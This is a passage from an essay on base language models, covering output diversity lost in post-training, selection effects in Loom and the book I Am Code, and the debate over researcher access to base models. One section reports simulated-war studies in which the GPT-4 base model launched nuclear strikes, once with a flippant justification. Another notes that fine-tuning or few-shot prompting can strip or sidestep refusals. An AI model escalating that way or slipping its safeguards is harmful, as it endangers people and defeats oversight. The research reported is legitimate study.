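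Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, looked for the stage at which a model's outputs lose their variety. They used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They generated 16 outputs for every prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The "Think" version learned from the worked reasoning of two other models, and the "Instruct" version from a broader mix of sources. A third version, "RL-Zero", was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

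| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The changes are in percentage points of the base model's variety. Supervised fine-tuning removed the most variety, which is consistent with the correction about text-davinci-002. But the reinforcement learning here mostly rewarded answers that a program could check, so the results provide little evidence about RLHF. Preference training is closer to RLHF because it trains a model to favour the better of two answers, and it removed a good deal of variety from the Instruct version.

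Some of the lost variety was undesirable. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the narrowing remained when Karouzos and colleagues considered only correct answers, so most of what had disappeared was wrong code. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the narrowing remained. In creative writing, the Think and Instruct versions lost about 63% of their variety, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. AI judges may favour the same qualities that post-training encourages, but the result still counts against any simple claim that base models write better.

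*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that larger models lose more variety in post-training, although larger base models are not less varied, and that adding post-training examples reduces variety further. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traces a recurring story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias to training data. By 2026, the evidence that post-training usually narrows output was much stronger than anything janus had in 2022. It points to the whole process, in which the choice of training data matters a great deal, more than to RLHF alone.

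### Comparison with the GPT-4 base model

In November 2023 janus, one of the few outsiders with access to the GPT-4 base model, compared it with code-davinci-002 and found it much more intelligent. On technical subjects, code-davinci-002 often wrote nonsense and needed a lot of steering, whereas the GPT-4 base model's four continuations were often all correct and insightful.

But code-davinci-002 was easier to steer than the GPT-4 base model. By choosing the right continuations, janus could get earlier base models to almost any outcome that seemed possible. The GPT-4 base model sometimes kept to one interpretation of the prompt whichever continuations janus chose. It also reacted badly to flaws in the text, at times producing a complaint about the gibberish and then ending the document. Another user, Gaspode, said code-davinci-002 would gloss over contradictions or work them into a more surreal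 story.

These are one experienced user's impressions, with some help from friends. Janus drew them mostly from chat messages and was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to publish the outputs, so readers could not check them. Still, they suggest why someone might miss code-davinci-002 even with a more capable base model available.

### *I Am Code* and the effect of selection

The best-known literary work from code-davinci-002 is *I Am Code*, a book of poems published in August 2023. According to Daily Maverick's *The tortured 'I' in AI*, the project began in 2022, when Dan Selsam, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, showed the company's technology to three friends, Brent Katz, Josh Morgenthau and Simon Rich. The three, who became the book's editors, started with imitations of existing poets. West and Potts note that the editors think AI poems have got worse as newer models have had more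 tuning.

According to the publisher, Hachette Book Group (2023), the editors almost always used a temperature of 0.7, limited each output to 256 tokens and left the other settings at their defaults. A temperature below 1 favours more likely tokens, so they gave up some of the model's variety for coherence. They say they did not edit the poems, but they chose which ones to print and shaped the results through their prompts, which included examples and told the model which of its poems were good.

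Janus's most striking samples were even more heavily selected. Alexander quotes Harry Potter fan fiction in which the characters seem close to realising that a language model is writing them, and cheerfully calls it a "rigged demo". Janus had spent a long time choosing among continuations in Loom, then picked a favourite, and Alexander quoted the best parts of it.

Choosing among continuations in Loom may improve the text, but it probably adds little information compared with the model's sampling. In 20 rounds, each with four continuations of 100 tokens, the user contributes at most 40 bits, because a choice among four supplies at most 2 bits. If the model faces the equivalent of four equally likely options at every token, sampling the finished 2,000-token text settles about 4,000 bits, so by this measure the model supplies about 99% of the content.

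If one continuation in four is good, independently of the others, the chance of getting 20 good ones in a row without selection is about one in a trillion. This calculation exaggerates the user's role, because good text tends to lead to more good text. Still, selection probably explains much of why a long Loom text holds together, while the individual phrases and ideas come mostly from the model. A short poem needs less selection, since one lucky sample is enough, but a book of them still shows the model at its best.

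Picking the best of many outputs also favours base models in informal comparisons, because their outputs vary more widely. It is therefore unfair to compare a hand-picked base-model poem with a chatbot's first attempt. West and Potts avoided this problem by comparing five random poems from each model, and the base model still won on originality. Readers can judge other samples fairly only if they know how much output the author discarded. Janus published that information, along with the prompt and the generated text, for the passages in *Simulators* that GPT-3 had written.

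## Who should have access to base models

Janus could compare code-davinci-002 with the GPT-4 base model because OpenAI had let janus use both. OpenAI never opened the GPT-4 base model to the public, and by the end of September 2026 it had closed every base model in its API. Some people think a developer is entitled to withhold or withdraw base models. Others want developers to give vetted outsiders controlled access, and a third group trusts only models that anyone can download.

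### Reasons to withhold a base model

A base model has not been trained to refuse requests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report published with GPT-4 in March 2023, shows why that might worry a company. It compares the model OpenAI launched with an earlier version that had been trained to follow instructions but had few safeguards. The earlier version gave more detailed guidance on illegal activities and carried more risk in areas such as planning attacks. OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 and adding safeguards, including training it to refuse such requests. If OpenAI had also sold the base model, anyone who met a refusal could have switched to it.

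Base models also take up hardware that could run something more popular, a reason OpenAI itself has given. In July 2023, it announced the closure of its older text-completion models, partly to free computing capacity. It also labelled its Completions API "legacy" and wrote that it had no plans to release new models publicly through it. That API continues a piece of text, which is how people use a base model, while the newer Chat Completions API expects messages in a conversation. The decision therefore made another public base model from OpenAI unlikely. In September 2025, OpenAI cited "declining usage" when it announced the closure of its last two base models. In neither announcement did OpenAI mention base models' lack of refusals or competition from rivals.

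Outsiders have suggested other motives. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) attributes the closed release of leading models to a mixture of commercial concerns and growing concern about misuse. One plausible commercial concern is that a rival could train its own model on a base model's outputs, or learn from them how the company prepares its data. Zach Stein-Perlman argues in *Labs should give deeper model access to independent safety researchers* that companies want to avoid headlines about researchers getting a model to do scary things. Stein-Perlman also mentions a suggestion that companies restrict access so that safety researchers have to work for them, but doubts that this matters much. These motives are guesses, though a company would have good reason to worry about rivals whether or not it admitted this.

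### Controlled access for vetted outsiders

Structured access lets outsiders use a model through a system that the developer controls, without receiving the weights. Bucknall and Trager take the term from Shevlane, who defined it as "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The controls are meant to stop people from using the model harmfully and from modifying or copying it to escape the restrictions.

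Bucknall and Trager reviewed published safety research and interviewed researchers to find out what access to models they needed. Some researchers had dropped projects because they couldn't get a suitable model. Others had results they couldn't explain because they knew too little about how the developer had trained the model. The access researchers needed varied a lot by field. Most tests of a model's behaviour required only sending prompts and collecting outputs, but interpretability research, which tries to explain behaviour from a model's internal workings, often required inspecting and changing those workings.

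Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API" for sufficiently trusted researchers. It would keep old model versions available after new ones came out, show token probabilities, allow fine-tuning and provide more information about training. It would also offer families of related models that differ in a known way, such as their size or how the developer fine-tuned them.

For a few months in 2022 and 2023, the GPT-3.5 series came close to being such a family. Anyone with an account could send the same prompt to code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and a researcher at Conjecture needed all three to compare FeedME with RLHF. OpenAI then closed public access to code-davinci-002, the only one of the three that showed what the others had been like before post-training.

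Stein-Perlman argues that a company can give limited access to a moderate number of safety researchers and still keep control of its model, as long as it rules out kinds of access that would effectively leak the weights. For interpretability research, Stein-Perlman tentatively suggests that researchers could send their code to the company, which would run it on the model and return the results.

But support for researcher access doesn't always extend to base models. Stein-Perlman's list of useful kinds of access omits them, though it includes "helpful-only" models, which a developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to give evaluators the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model. A helpful-only model is better than a base model for testing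 dangerous abilities because it will answer questions directly, but it is no use for studying what post-training does because it has already been through it.

### Weights that anyone can download

Structured access lasts only as long as the developer wants it to, as OpenAI's approved researchers learned with code-davinci-002. Open weights avoid this problem because a developer can't take back a model once enough people have downloaded it. Nobody has to apply to use the model or explain what they want it for, and researchers can examine its internal workings. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2, a much weaker base model, in 2019, and researchers still experiment on it. It never released the weights of the original GPT-3 models, and nobody outside OpenAI has been able to use those models through its API since January 2024.

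This permanence is also the main objection to publishing weights, because the developer can't then monitor how people use them, add safeguards later or withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, a post from about 2024, says that past releases of weights seem to have been fine, but that such releases will probably become dangerous as models grow more powerful.

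This objection is much weaker for an old model. In 2022 code-davinci-002 was among the best language models, but as of late 2026 people can download far more capable ones. Publishing its weights now would probably give malicious users nothing new, and would reveal little of value to rivals. Publishing the weights of a current leading model would carry a real risk. A policy of publishing base models some years after their retirement would meet much of the demand from people who want to check old results, but it wouldn't help those who want to study the newest systems.

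### A hard tool with few users

The case for closing base models is stronger if hardly anyone can use them. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers in GPT-4. According to a footnote in the system card, OpenAI left the base model out of its main comparison because these experts had trouble using it to bring out the behaviours they were looking for.

Few people seem to have wanted access to the GPT-4 base model. In a 2026 online discussion of model access, one participant recalled that OpenAI had given it freely to outsiders who asked on Slack, but that most didn't care about it because the post-trained model was so much more useful. Another participant remembered it the same way, but added that unreleased models had since become much harder to get and might now need government approval. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the usual picture of janus as one of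 a privileged few, unless only a few people asked. OpenAI does not appear to have published any figures.

The system card's finding is less damaging than it looks, because the testers were specialists in subjects such as chemistry, law and cybersecurity, and most had probably never learned to write prompts for a base model. They wanted a model to respond to questions and requests, which base models do poorly. Janus had long practice at working around that weakness.

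Some research also requires base models. West and Potts needed the same model before and after post-training, and Karouzos and colleagues needed a copy from each stage. A more capable chatbot would not have helped either group. Research tools usually have few users, so low demand is a poor reason to refuse researchers who ask for access, even if it is a good reason not to sell base models as a mass product.

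"Declining usage" is weak evidence too, because the two base models OpenAI still offered were unattractive. OpenAI rated the intelligence of davinci-002, the better of the two, as "Low", and told most customers to use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Its knowledge stopped in September 2021, and it cost $2 per million input tokens, compared with $0.15 for GPT-4o mini, a far more capable chat model. Customers who ignored davinci-002 might still have wanted a base model as strong as GPT-4.

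### The GPT-4 base model in simulated wars

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that a base model can behave dangerously. The researchers simulated eight invented nations dealing with one another for 14 days, with the same language model making the decisions for all eight. Each day, the model wrote private reasoning for each nation and then chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. A separate model summarised the consequences before the next day began. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, which started with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident.

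They sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave level x a score of 2ˣ − 4. De-escalation therefore scored −2, a neutral action 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. These are the results for the scenario with no starting incident:

| Model | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
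| GPT-4 base model | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.87 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.44 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.79 |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.78 |

The base model chose the most extreme actions unusually often. It launched about two and a half nuclear strikes per nation in each simulation, while the finished GPT-4 launched none in any scenario. Its reasoning could be flippant, and it once justified a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." Its average escalation score was still slightly lower than that of GPT-3.5, which had been trained with RLHF. GPT-3.5 took about twice as many actions and escalated more often in milder ways.

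This might reflect nearly random choices rather than a preference for war. If two of the 27 available actions were nuclear, a program choosing at random would pick one of them about 7.4% of the time. The base model wasn't choosing entirely at random, since a fifth of its actions were messages to other nations. But its prompt contained long instructions and a required answer format, which suit a model trained to follow instructions. The base model may often have continued the text with a plausible-looking action without taking the situation into account.

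Post-training gave GPT-4 the ability to follow instructions and an aversion to harm, and the experiment can't separate their effects. A helpful-only version of GPT-4 would have been a useful third comparison. Rivera and colleagues expected the base model to be less precise and less careful. They reported its results separately and stressed that it did not represent models in commercial use. They included it because other researchers had found that safety training seemed easy to reverse. That finding also weakens the case for withholding base models, at least where people can already download or fine-tune the post-trained version.

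Later experiments suggest that the results depend heavily on the set-up. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of the study with a small Mistral model. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted reduced the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. Rivera and colleagues had run the GPT-4 base model at a temperature of 1 without such a prompt. But the Mistral model had some instruction training, so the same changes might not work on a base model.

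Newer post-trained models are not reliably peaceful either. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen, and no model gave way or withdrew, even when it was losing badly. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 76 crisis scenarios to eight models, which recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use more than 1.9% of the time. When Jensen and colleagues gave the models the same prompt five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts.

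Neither study included a base model, and their designs differ too much from that of the 2024 study for a direct comparison. Together, the experiments are a good argument against letting any language model make military decisions, but they have little bearing on whether a researcher should be able to study a base model.

A more relevant danger is that someone might use a base model to get harmful information. Base models are hard to use, which offers some protection, since an attacker would get more help from a helpful-only model. But a skilled user can still get answers by putting examples in the prompt, and anyone who can fine-tune a base model can train it to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse. A developer could reduce the risk from fine-tuning by letting researchers only sample from the model.

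### Access through personal contacts

After OpenAI closed public access to code-davinci-002, one unofficial way to reach it was through an intermediary who passed on other people's requests. The post advertising this, *Researchers and writers can apply for proxy access*, recommended using Loomsidian, a version of janus's Loom, to work with the model. For people who didn't want to apply, it listed two publicly available base models, davinci-002 and one from the Canadian company Cohere.

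The scheme had an advantage over OpenAI's own programme for researchers because it was also open to writers. But the post gave no selection criteria, and applicants had to find it themselves, which favoured people who already read AI safety forums. The arrangement could also last only as long as OpenAI kept serving the model to whoever ran the proxy.

Access to newer models often depended just as much on personal connections. Even if outsiders could get the GPT-4 base model by sending a Slack message, they first had to know about it and share a Slack channel with someone at OpenAI. *AI labs can boost external safety research* names individual academics whom OpenAI had allowed to fine-tune GPT-4 in 2023. Its entry for Anthropic lists no outsiders with fine-tuning or deep access "except for Ryan".

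Informal access is quick, and a company may reasonably prefer to start with people it trusts. But informal access tends to exclude researchers in other countries and fields, and critics nobody at the company knows. Companies can vet applicants formally, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in programmes that let outside organisations apply to use their models for cybersecurity work with fewer restrictions. Neither seems to have a comparable programme for base models.

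### The end of OpenAI's public base models

In October 2024, OpenAI stopped customers from starting new fine-tuning runs on its last public base models, davinci-002 and the smaller babbage-002. Microsoft retired its Azure copies on 27 January 2025. On 26 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would shut down both models on 28 September 2026, giving users just over a year's notice, compared with three days for code-davinci-002.

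Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reported in early October that both models were gone, and OpenAI's *All models* now lists them as shut down. OpenAI recommended GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5 mini as replacements, but both are instruction-following models, and OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 mini on 11 December 2026. In 2023 OpenAI offered users of the original GPT-3 base models another base model, but this time it had none to offer, and there is none on its current list.

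OpenAI tells developers that in some cases they may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity. It does not promise this for any particular model, and few academic groups could afford it.

### What people can download instead

The open-weight models on OpenAI's list are not a substitute for base models. OpenAI post-trained the two it released in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and did not publish their base versions.

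Some other developers have given more access to their base models. Meta published base versions of Llama 3.1, the largest with 405 billion parameters, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI released the base models behind DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Olmo 3, which includes a copy of the model from every stage of training, comes closest to the model family that Bucknall and Trager wanted. But not every release includes a base version, and a developer that has published one may not do so again.

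These models are better than code-davinci-002 for most purposes because they are more capable and nobody can switch them off. The largest need expensive hardware, so many researchers would have to rent it or use a smaller model.

Recent base models can't replace code-davinci-002 for checking the 2022 papers. They may also have picked up some of a chatbot's habits before any post-training, which may matter to people who share janus's interests. OpenAI's training data for code-davinci-002 ended in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. The web now contains a great deal of text written by chatbots, and some developers add instructions and worked answers to the later stages of pretraining. Olmo 3's developers published its training data, so researchers can at least check how much of this material it contains.
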